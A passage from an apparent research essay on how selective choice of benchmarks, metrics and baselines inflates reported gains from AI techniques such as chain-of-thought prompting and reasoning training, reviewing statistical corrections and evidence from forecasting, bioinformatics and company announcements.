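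The drop from 11 to 7 is an example of the winner's curse, in which a result chosen for being large tends to owe part of its size to chance. The second run would fall to 3 if all the variation were noise, and would give 11 again if all of it were real. A result can therefore replicate perfectly and still be nearly four times too high as an estimate of the typical gain.

Most of the literature on selective publication is about noise. Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, simulated medical studies with a true odds ratio of 1.10 (1 means no association) and looked only at those that reached statistical significance. Their median odds ratio was 1.23 with 1,000 people in each group and 1.51 with 250, because a small study can reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect. In his account, this kind of inflation requires both a threshold and studies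 too small to pass it reliably, so larger studies remove it.

Repeating each comparison would remove only part of the inflation. If developers ran every comparison enough times to eliminate the noise and then published the best of five, the spread would fall to 0.4 and the published gain to 10^(0.477 + 0.4 × 1.163), or about 9. That is closer to the truth than the 11 published with noisy measurements. But the true gain on the chosen benchmark would rise from 7 to 9, because developers could more reliably find the benchmark where their technique does unusually well.

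Developers may not need to run the other benchmarks, because they usually know what a technique is for. A group that has given a model a calendar, for example, will test it on questions about dates. If developers correctly guess which of five benchmarks suits the technique best and test only that one, the published gain is again about 9. This inflation does not come from noise, and there are no unpublished results to uncover.

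### How the choices add up

Besides a benchmark, developers choose a metric, a baseline, the size of model to feature and the number that goes into the abstract. If each choice shifts the log gain by its own amount, the errors in the log gain add, so the corresponding factors in the gain itself multiply.

The example continues with some invented but moderate spreads. Choosing the best of five benchmarks multiplies the gain by 3.8. Choosing the better of two metrics, with a spread of 0.2, multiplies it by 1.3. Choosing the more favourable of two baselines, with a spread of 0.3, multiplies it by about 1.5, as does choosing the best of three model sizes, with a spread of 0.2. Each of the last three choices has a much smaller effect than the choice of benchmark, but together they nearly triple the result. All four choices multiply the gain by close to 11, so a typical gain of 3 becomes a headline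 gain of about 32.

Ioannidis demonstrated the same effect on one simulated dataset of 250 people. He varied which random variables he adjusted for, which people he excluded, and how he classified five doubtful observations. The odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.88. He calls the ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest, here 1.95, the vibration ratio. He notes that this variation would be harmless if researchers presented all the analyses or picked one at random.

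The choice of baseline can matter more than it does in the example with invented numbers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics faster. Of 76 articles that reported beating a standard numerical method, 60 had used a weak version of that method. Many compared a fast, rough machine-learning solver with a standard solver set to much higher accuracy, although the standard solver would also have been faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. Three articles gave the result against a weaker baseline in the abstract and the result against a stronger one later in the text, so someone compiling results from the abstracts alone would have recorded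 the larger gains.

Selective publication can inflate an average gain without anyone lying. Every score can be accurate, and every choice can have a decent reason. Researchers may pick a benchmark because it is relevant to the technique, use a baseline because earlier papers did, and leave results out of a headline because it has to be short. The model also applies when no single person makes all the choices. One team may drop a project after a poor first result, a reviewer may find a small gain uninteresting, and someone compiling results may look up only well-known papers. Andrews and Kasy do not try to separate researchers' decisions from those of journals, since the combined effect on the published results is the same either way.

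### Correcting a published average

If selection distorts results in a known way, statisticians should be able to correct the distortion. They have worked on this for decades, mainly for medicine, psychology and economics.

Rosenthal (1979) pointed out in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* that nobody can tell how many studies researchers have run but never reported. In the extreme case, journals print the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% sit in file drawers. He therefore calculated how many unreported null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion. If the number is implausibly large, the conclusion is probably safe.

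The same calculation can be applied to gains. Suppose the developers of ten techniques, each with a typical gain of 3, publish the best of five results. The published gains average 11. About twelve unpublished gains of exactly 1, meaning no improvement, would bring the overall average down to 3. In this example, however, the developers held back forty results, which average about 2.1. The calculation assumes that unpublished results show no improvement, but they are actually the lower results the developers found. It also doesn't show whether there are many unpublished results or none.

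Later methods model the selection itself. Once the publication probabilities are known, a statistician can calculate what the published results would look like for each possible true effect and look for the one that matches the results in print. For a single study, Andrews and Kasy choose the true effect at which the observed result would be the median of the published ones. In the running example, it is enough to match the average. If the threshold is 5 and the spread is 0.5, only a typical gain of 3 produces a published average of 10.7, so the statistician can correct 10.7 to 3. This requires only relative probabilities, because halving every chance of publication leaves the mix of published results unchanged.

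The publication rule is hard to determine. Andrews and Kasy give two ways to estimate it, one of which uses systematic replications. Without selection, an original study and a replication of the same size are interchangeable, so a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. Any imbalance shows how much more likely significant results are to be published. They applied this method to 18 economics experiments that another group had repeated, and estimated that significant results were more than thirty times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. That figure also reflects the replicators' choice of an important significant finding from each paper. After the correction, the 95% confidence intervals of twelve studies included zero, compared with two before.

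The other way uses only published studies and compares precise estimates with imprecise ones. If imprecise studies report systematically larger effects, those that found smaller effects probably went unpublished. This works only if a study's precision is unrelated to the true effect it measures.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried a correction of this sort on machine learning. They studied programs that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech, a field in which papers with less data report higher accuracy, even though more data should improve accuracy. They modelled reported accuracy as a learning curve plus noise and overfitting, both of which shrink as the dataset grows, and assumed that teams publish only results above some threshold. Fitting this model gave an estimate of the best accuracy the field could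 reach, which they compared with large later studies. For Alzheimer's disease they estimated 88% (range 84% to 96%), and the later study reported 91%. For schizophrenia they estimated 73% (70% to 81%), and the later study reported 80%. For autism they estimated 87% (80% to 93%), and the later study reported 75%. The later results fell within the estimated range for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, but the autism estimate was 12 percentage points too high even after correction.

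### Why correction is fragile for gains from AI techniques

Estimates of the gain from a technique usually rest on a handful of results, and correcting for selection magnifies their errors. Suppose someone has five published gains from the running example and knows both the threshold and the true spread. By chance alone, the average of the five will fall outside the range from 8 to 14 about a third of the time. A published average of 14 gives a corrected typical gain of 6.6, while a published average of 8 gives 0.7, which would mean that the technique does harm. The correction is this sensitive because the threshold makes good and bad techniques look alike, so a small difference between published averages corresponds to a large difference between true ones.

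In practice, the compiler must also estimate the selection rule. Van Assen's *Low(er) precision of estimators of selection models* reports that selection models that divided results into three or four ranges could not give good estimates from ten observations. Even with a hundred observations, the estimated average had up to 7.5 times the variance of an ordinary average. Van Assen still prefers these models where an ordinary average would be precise and badly wrong, but he considers their need for data an open problem.

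Large real variation makes the inflation harder to correct, because the correction depends heavily on the assumed spread. With the threshold still at 5 and the published average at 10.7, a compiler who assumes a spread of 0.4 will infer a typical gain of 5.3, while one who assumes 0.6 will infer 1.5. The published results are a poor guide to which assumption is right because, as *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen, 2016) points out, selection typically makes effects look too similar as well as too large. In the example, the gains above the threshold have a spread of only 0.26, about half the true value. A compiler who used that figure would correct 10.7 only to about 9.

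McShane and colleagues found in simulations that methods that assume the same effect in every study give biased answers when effects differ. They recommend using selection models mainly for sensitivity analysis, by trying several plausible selection rules and reporting the range of answers. For the running example, that range would include both "barely helps" and "helps fivefold", because a few selected results can't support a narrower one.

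Comparing precise results with imprecise ones is not promising as a correction either. Compute-equivalent gains seldom come with a standard error. Where one could be calculated, precision is probably related to the gain, since difficult benchmarks such as OCWCourses tend to have both few questions and large gains. Irsova, Bom and colleagues add in *Spurious Precision in Meta-Analysis* that researchers can also influence the reported precision. In their simulations, a modest amount of this influence made selection models unreliable, and a simple average sometimes did better. None of these corrections can fix the underlying comparisons, so if a weak baseline inflated every result, the corrected average will include that inflation.

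The most serious obstacle is that developers can select on the real difference b as well as on the measured result. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in the preprint of their paper, considered publication that depends on both the true effect and the estimate. In that case, replications can still be used to correct each individual study for the winner's curse, but no longer to work out how true effects are distributed across all studies, published or not. For benchmarks, this means that a technique that helps a lot nearly everywhere can produce the same published gains and the same replications as one that helps a lot only on the few benchmarks its developers chose.

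## Do researchers and AI companies choose favourable benchmarks?

If developers publish only the best of five benchmark results, a technique with a typical gain of 3 can appear to have a gain of 11. It is hard to know whether developers do this, because outsiders seldom see the results they leave out. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as forecasting and bioinformatics, and much of it shows only that researchers would benefit from choosing favourable benchmarks.

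### How much the choice could matter

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can make a forecasting method look better. They tested seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks for forecasting series such as tourist numbers or road traffic. They ran every method on a collection of standard datasets, then worked out how high each could rank if its developers reported only the most favourable subset of those datasets.

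With four datasets, a typical number for papers in the field, a favourable choice of datasets could put six of the thirteen methods (46%) first and ten (77%) in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were seven (54%) and twelve (92%). Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but with six, ten of the thirteen could still reach the top three.

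The 46% is the share of methods that come first in at least one of the 715 possible choices of four datasets out of thirteen. (The text gives the number of datasets as thirteen, but the list has fourteen entries, which would allow 1,001 choices.) The developers of these methods could truthfully report a first place if they searched hard enough. The figure does not measure how many published claims are wrong, and a team that picked four datasets blindly could easily miss the favourable ones. Choosing datasets selectively would also help some methods more than others. A classical method called ETS ranked well on almost every dataset, while two of the neural networks, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset.

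Rankings are a poor measure of the size of a gain, since two nearly equal methods can swap places over a tiny difference. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) give an example with sizes in *The UCR Time Series Archive*. They maintain a large collection of datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeats or leaf outlines. The standard baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar series in the training data. Dau and colleagues invented a deliberately silly variant that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing them, and wrote a mock paper about it.

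The mock paper reports results on 20 datasets, and the variant wins on all of them. It lowers the error rate by 2.7 percentage points on average and by as much as 6.8. These results are real, but they were selected from an archive of 85 datasets. The variant wins by at least one point on only 19 of the 85, and the mock paper uses all 19 plus one near miss. The variant's losses are generally larger than its wins, and on a set of medical images its error rate is 23 points higher than the baseline's. A reader would probably see through such a crude idea, but Dau and colleagues point out that many respectable-looking algorithms also do a little better on a few datasets and a lot worse on most.

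Benchmarks for AI models leave similar room for choice. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE and ranked the models again for each of the 70 ways of choosing four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and there were nearly 60 different versions of the top three. They repeated the exercise elsewhere:

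- On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, the three categories (ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and questions about the layout of a scene) disagreed completely about which of 32 models was best.
- On Long Range Arena, which tests models on very long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that they ranked separately.
- On 46 Atari games, the ranking of seven methods on a single game had an average correlation of only about 0.49 with their overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

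More recent leaderboards have the same weakness. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. The paper checked whether the winner's lead was more than a small fraction of the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would stay ahead without the fifth of the tasks that favoured it most. In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one check.

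Oh also found that adding tasks does not always help. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, winners failed about as often when the comparison used all 57 subjects as when it used seven. More datasets did help in the forecasting experiment. The results probably differ because an exam's subjects resemble one another, so adding more does little to test a lead that rests on a few of them.

### Positive results in neighbouring fields

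These experiments show that developers have plenty of room to choose favourable benchmarks. To see whether anyone does, researchers have compared published results with what we would expect if authors reported everything.

In their review of machine learning for fluid equations, McGreivy and Hakim looked for missing negative results as well as weak baselines. They found 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver with that of a standard method. The machine-learning solver was faster in 76 and slower in four, and the other two reported similar or varied performance. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. A high success rate is weak evidence of hidden failures, because researchers usually keep improving a method until it beats something.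 McGreivy and Hakim therefore looked for a case in which they knew the result was bad.

McGreivy and Hakim describe a natural experiment with physics-informed neural networks, a popular kind of solver that is far slower than standard methods. They collected 60 articles that used these networks on fluid equations. They argue that the researchers must have known the networks were slow, partly because this is common knowledge and partly because the researchers had run standard solvers themselves to check accuracy. Only five of the 60 abstracts (8%) mentioned speed relative to standard methods, compared with 61 of the 76 abstracts (80%) for articles whose solvers had outperformed standard methods. They conclude that researchers almost always highlight good results and rarely report bad ones.

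This contrast is hard to interpret because the review included winning articles only if they reported speed. All 76 therefore report it, compared with only seven of the other 60. Among articles that report speed, 61 of the 76 winners (80%) and five of the seven others (71%) mention it in the abstract. So nearly the whole difference lies in whether articles report speed at all, which the review's rules fixed at 100% for the winners. A fair test would also include articles that had fast solvers but didn't report their speed. There are probably few of these, since speed is the main reason for building such a solver, so the bias is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain. If the slowness is common knowledge, authors may also leave it out because they see no need to repeat what every reader knows.

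Speed is also a metric, whereas benchmark selection is about which tasks authors report. On task selection, McGreivy and Hakim cite six articles that gave run times for some equations but not others, and two that highlighted only the equation with the best result. They noticed these cases while reading, so eight out of 76 articles is not a reliable rate. They say they have evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

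Surveys of papers that introduce new methods also find few reported failures. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, searched three years of seven journals in bioinformatics, statistics and machine learning and found 55 papers that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that it was worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

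Boulesteix and colleagues sorted the 43 papers into three groups of roughly equal size: those that called the new method superior, those that called it about as accurate but better in some other way, and those that found it merely similar. None was negative, but perhaps a third reported no particular advantage. The median comparison used only five datasets, few enough for the choice of datasets to matter a good deal. Boulesteix and colleagues list searching for a flattering dataset first among their reasons for expecting bias, but they did not count how often it happens.

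New methods might also win because they are better. To account for this, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, compared the same pairs of programs across papers. The programs clean up raw data from a chip used in genetics. For each pair, they checked whether the newer program beat the older one in the paper that introduced it, and whether it did so in later papers by people who had developed neither.

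The newer program won 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the papers that introduced it, but only 64% of 77 later comparisons. If new programs were no better than old ones, we would expect about 50%. Measured against that baseline, the apparent advantage was roughly a third as large in the later comparisons, though this count ignores how large each win was. The sample is small, and the person who classified the results knew which group each paper belonged to.

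This is the best evidence here that developers' own comparisons are too favourable, because each pair serves as its own control. It does not show how much of the problem comes from the choice of datasets. Buchka and colleagues mention other causes, such as developers looking for a bug when their own program does badly but accepting a bad result for a competitor's. Someone compiling published gains could use different test data to correct for a flattering choice of datasets, but this would not correct for a badly tuned competitor.

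### What AI companies highlight

AI companies now announce many of their results in blog posts and press releases, where no reviewer can ask for a missing benchmark. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied these announcements for 139 model releases in 2025 from eleven prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the main announcement of each release. They merged different names for the same test and counted different sizes of one model as a single release.

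The announcements used 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the 2025 round of the AIME mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, and others listed it under headings such as reasoning. Companies had wholly or partly developed 36 of the benchmarks they used to evaluate their own models.

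Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. The figures show that readers can't easily compare companies, but not that companies picked the benchmarks on which they scored well. The dataset covers which benchmarks appeared but not how the scores compared with those on benchmarks left out.

Many benchmarks would be rarely used even if companies did not pick favourable ones. The study covers systems that produce text, code, images, audio or video, and a video benchmark cannot test a model that only produces text. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other companies had little time to adopt them. The two headline percentages also overlap, because a benchmark that appears in only one release necessarily has only one user. Of the 146 single-user benchmarks, 89 appeared once, and each of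 the other 57 was used repeatedly by one company. A company that reuses a benchmark across releases is not choosing it afresh for its latest score, though it may have settled on that benchmark because its models do well on it.

The study also excluded model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. A benchmark missing from a blog post may be in the model card, where it would be less prominent but still public. Announcements mostly report a whole model's scores rather than the gain from a single technique, and the study did not examine whether companies publish such gains selectively.

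*GardenBench* (2026), which introduces a small daily test of language models, already repeats the finding without these qualifications. It cites Baack and colleagues for the statement that developers often publish their evaluations selectively. This is true in the sense that announcements include a selection of evaluations, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the companies hid bad scores. *GardenBench* also reports that outside researchers measured 65.2% on MMLU for a Gemini model, while Google had reported 71.8% with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. That gap is a reason to distrust a developer's score, but it is not evidence of benchmark selection, since both sides used the same benchmark.

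*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found gaps in language coverage that are easier to interpret, because it started from a type of task and looked for results. It audited 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual benchmark. In a table of the models against the available multilingual datasets, 93% of the cells were empty. An average of published results is therefore a poor guide to most languages. If a technique helps less in Swahili than in English, the average will overstate the gain for Swahili speakers. An empty cell could mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and didn't publish the score.

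### Innocent reasons for leaving a benchmark out

Developers leave out benchmarks for many reasons other than hiding a bad score. Whatever the reason, the average reported gain is too high if the omitted benchmarks would have shown smaller gains. Some common reasons make this more likely than others do.

One reason to drop a benchmark is that models have nearly solved it. Dehghani and colleagues describe a life cycle in which a benchmark gains popularity, attracts intense competition, and then loses researchers' interest once further progress on it means little. Baack and colleagues saw signs of this during 2025, when announcements featured mathematics and coding less often and tasks for AI agents more often. No technique can add many points to a score that is already near 100%, so dropping such benchmarks raises the average gain in points. It could raise or lower the average compute-equivalent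 gain, because extra compute also adds little near the ceiling.

Developers might also drop a benchmark because it is faulty, though this seems to explain less. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions that Baack and colleagues counted came after that review.

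Limited computing power is often a good reason to test on only some of the available datasets. Dau and colleagues praise a paper that used 17 datasets from their archive and explained that these were relatively small and the algorithm was slow. Choosing datasets by size is harmless if the method helps as much on large datasets as on small ones, and readers who know the rule can at least judge whether that is plausible. Dau and colleagues are more critical of authors who cite a lack of space, since one small chart can show results for every dataset in the archive.

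Relevance is the hardest reason to judge. Informer and several later forecasting methods are designed to predict far into the future, and Roque and colleagues note that their developers tested them on a few datasets with very long series. N-BEATS had a more traditional aim, and its developers used collections of many short series. Both choices make sense. But Informer's developers also released new datasets with the paper that introduced their method, and developers of later methods adopted those datasets as a standard test.

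Choosing a narrow set of benchmarks is legitimate if the claim is equally narrow. The claim that Informer is good at long-range forecasts should be tested on long-range forecasts, and adding short ones would only make the result less clear. Dropping irrelevant benchmarks almost always raises the average gain, because a benchmark is irrelevant to a technique when the technique should do little there. Whether the higher average is wrong depends on which tasks it is supposed to describe. Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) write in *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* that whether datasets count as interchangeable is "in the eye of the beholder".

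Developers are also less free to choose benchmarks than the re-ranking experiments suggest. Dehghani and colleagues note that reviewers regularly ask why a paper omits a well-known dataset, which pushes everyone towards the same tests. They checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one reported results on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. An author in that area could not quietly drop GLUE after a bad result. Authors have more choice in fields without an agreed set of tests, such as recommender systems and reinforcement learning.

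A shared set of tests moves the choice from individual teams to the research community, but it doesn't remove the bias. Seven of the eight GLUE tasks that Dehghani and colleagues count require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which suits Transformers particularly well. They suggest that researchers might have put more effort into other designs if the benchmark had used equally sensible tasks of another kind. Even if every paper reported every GLUE task, the average would still favour techniques that help models relate texts.

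### The missing record

To measure benchmark selection directly, we would need the scores from every benchmark a team ran, including those it didn't publish. We could then check whether the published gains were larger than the unpublished ones. None of the studies above had this data.

Boulesteix and colleagues explain that examples are scarce because "such stories essentially remain unpublished." In *Publication Bias in Methodological Computational Research*, Boulesteix et al. (2015) tried to collect them through a pilot study of research efforts that never reached print. They present the study mainly as a way to gain experience with this kind of data, and they discuss the problems they ran into. The study does not estimate how often researchers suppress bad results.

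A fixed collection of datasets is a partial check on selective reporting, because it shows what an author could have reported. When a paper gives results for 22 of the 85 datasets in the UCR archive, anyone can list the other 63. From about 2006 to 2011, the archive's maintainers gave access only to people who informally promised to test on every dataset. Some still used a subset, and Dau and colleagues suspect that a few of these authors avoided citing the archive so that nobody would notice. They don't accuse any particular author of cherry-picking, because an outsider can't tell whether the datasets were chosen before or after the results were seen.

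More basic information is missing about the gain from a single technique. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on openly available language models, recommends that developers publish a controlled comparison with and without each part they present as new, or say that they ran none. It also recommends that they say when a result comes from a single run. Disclosing either fact requires no compute. At present, when a report gives no such comparison, a reader cannot tell whether the developers skipped the test or ran it and left out an unfavourable result.

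## Do gains shrink when techniques are tested on more benchmarks?

Outsiders can't see the results that developers leave out, but they can test a technique on benchmarks that its developers did not choose. If the developers chose favourable benchmarks, the gain should be smaller on the others. A gain can also shrink because the first result was partly luck, because the new test has a stronger baseline, or because it uses a different model. Only shrinkage caused by the change of tasks is evidence of benchmark selection bias.

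### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its steps before answering. In the original 2022 version, the prompt contained a few questions with worked solutions, and the model imitated them. The technique needs no extra training, but its longer answers can take up to ten times as much computation. Davidson and colleagues list its gain as above 9 "on many benchmarks".

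They based this on published scores for three sizes of PaLM. On GSM8K and MAWPS, two sets of maths word problems, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter model did. The larger model took about 9 times as much compute to train, so they put the gain at about 9. They got the same figure on a set of questions about sport. On a task of joining letters from several words, the gain was above 67. They reported smaller gains on the other mathematical and common-sense benchmarks but gave no figures.

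In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data that Lanham and colleagues had published in 2023, covering eight benchmarks and models of several sizes, with and without chain of thought. They drew a line through the scores of the 52-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models without chain of thought, and used it to estimate the gain from chain of thought for the smaller model. On seven benchmarks the gain was between 1.2 (MMLU) and 2 (HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). The geometric mean is about 1.5.

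On the eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, the estimated gain was 0.05, equivalent to cutting the training compute to a twentieth. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate meaningless and note that chain of thought raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score on Aqua by more than 10 points. The estimate came out below 1 because, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the line slopes downwards and a higher score corresponds to a smaller model. If the larger model had been ahead by the same margin, the same calculation would have given a gain of 20.

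Benchmark selection bias may explain only part of the drop from above 9 to about 1.5, because the models changed as well as the tasks. PaLM 540B was undertrained for its size, which made chain of thought look better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues expected the later models to be less undertrained, mainly because researchers had by then learned how much data large models need.

The estimation method also changed. The fitted line could estimate a gain as small as 1.5, which was too small to estimate by comparing PaLM models of different sizes.

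A benchmark with usable estimates from both sets of models would help to separate these explanations. None of the seven benchmarks with usable estimates here has a figure in the earlier analysis, and the estimate failed for the eighth, the only mathematical one. The shrinkage therefore comes from some mixture of differences in tasks, models and method, and these data can't show how much each contributed.

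### The same technique in different domains

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives much better evidence about tasks. The researchers searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers. They sorted the 1,218 comparisons in these papers by type of task.

Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. Sprague and colleagues don't count this small gain as a success, because chain of thought uses more computation and a fair comparison would give the baseline the same amount.

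They also found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but most tests of common sense and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. On the 13 datasets they had classed as knowledge, common sense or "soft" reasoning, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain, and 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

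Some of MMLU's subjects are mathematical, so Sprague and colleagues separated out the questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. These accounted for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. The test is crude, since it can depend on how a model writes its answer, but it shows how a gain on a broad exam can come almost entirely from one kind of question.

These tests used the same models for every kind of task, so undertrained models can't explain the difference between domains. The gain shrank because the tasks changed, so the average gain depends on the mix of tasks. In the published comparisons, chain of thought added an average of 11.4 points on symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, and 0.7 points on other tasks. At those rates, the average gain is about 1.8 points for someone who spends a tenth of their work on the first group of tasks, and about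 6 points for someone who spends half.

A paper that tests only mathematics will report a gain near the top of that range. Sprague and colleagues note that researchers evaluate many "reasoning" methods only in mathematics. They cite Mistral Large 2, whose developer announced an effort to improve its reasoning and supported this with scores on GSM8K and MATH. The small gains in other domains were also published, and anyone who collected results by domain could have found them. This bias therefore comes more from which domains researchers examine than from hidden results.

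Sprague and colleagues also investigated why the technique helps where it does. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then compared different ways of getting from the plan to the answer. Little of the improvement came from having a plan, and most came from working through the steps and keeping track of intermediate results. In most settings, accuracy was higher still when a conventional program executed the plan. Chain of thought would therefore often show no gain, even on the tasks where it helps most, if it were compared with a model that could run code.

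The technique lowers accuracy on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on tasks where deliberate thinking makes people perform worse, and model accuracy dropped sharply on three of them. In the worst case, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o. These results are a poor basis for estimating the technique's average effect, because the researchers looked for tasks where thinking was likely to hurt.

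### Reasoning models

Developers create reasoning models by building chain of thought into training. They let a model attempt many problems and use reinforcement learning to make the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. The model also learns to write much longer solutions.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much extra training compute this was worth. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different amounts of compute, then used it to estimate each reasoning model's gain over the plain model it had probably come from. Besides the estimate of about 9 times for o1 on GPQA Diamond, they estimated gains on the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME contest. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times,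 with a central value of around 10.

The pairing is partly guesswork. OpenAI's o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. The gains were also uneven across these three similar benchmarks. With its largest allowance for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH.

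Part of the gain comes from using more computation per question. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the compute-equivalent gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to extended thinking.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) divided up the same data differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord compared this line with the older model's score at the same number of tokens, counted only that gap as the effect of training, and attributed the rest of the improvement to writing more tokens.

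| Benchmark | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (hardest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's split differs from Epoch AI's partly because Epoch AI credited training with the whole improvement of the version without extended thinking, although that version already wrote longer answers. Training still matters in Ord's figures, since it teaches the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. But the figures also show that the baseline is weak, because the plain model gives one short answer while the reasoning model may use many times as much computation on the question. A plain model given the same amount of computation, for example through majority voting, would probably score higher, which would reduce the measured gain on the same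 benchmarks.

Epoch AI also checked whether the improvement was confined to a few benchmarks. It compared matching reasoning and plain models on every benchmark in its collection that had scores for both. About 10% of these benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. On most of the others, the reasoning models scored more than 5 percentage points higher.

This counts against a large selection bias for techniques as general as reasoning training. If the estimated gain had come from a few unusually favourable benchmarks, most of the collection should have shown little improvement. Epoch AI says it typically chooses benchmarks for their importance to AI progress or their economic relevance, so it has no obvious reason to favour reasoning models. But the wider check measured improvement in percentage points, and 5 points can correspond to a large or a small compute-equivalent gain. The check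 therefore supports the claim that reasoning training helps on many benchmarks, but not that the compute-equivalent gain is around 10 on all of them.

Epoch AI itself gives a less favourable interpretation. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on these because it needs a reliable reward. The collection could therefore include a wide range of benchmarks and still omit much of the work that reasoning training helps least. Reasoning models barely improved on a test of creative writing or on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and editing from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

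However, how easily a task's answers can be checked only imperfectly predicts where models improve. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and had probably used more training compute. Gains that hold up across existing benchmarks could still be overstated, because testing on more of them can't reveal a bias that affects nearly all of them.

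### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model only on mathematics and then testing it on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had been through only its initial training. Using about 47,000 mathematics problems, they trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another by fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model.

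They tested both on four benchmarks in each of three groups. The second group included coding, science, planning and medical questions. The third contained tasks that need little step-by-step reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following formatting instructions. The table shows average scores, with an extra row that excludes the planning benchmark, ACPBench.

| Benchmarks | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
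|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 36.6% | 46.2% | 37.5% |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

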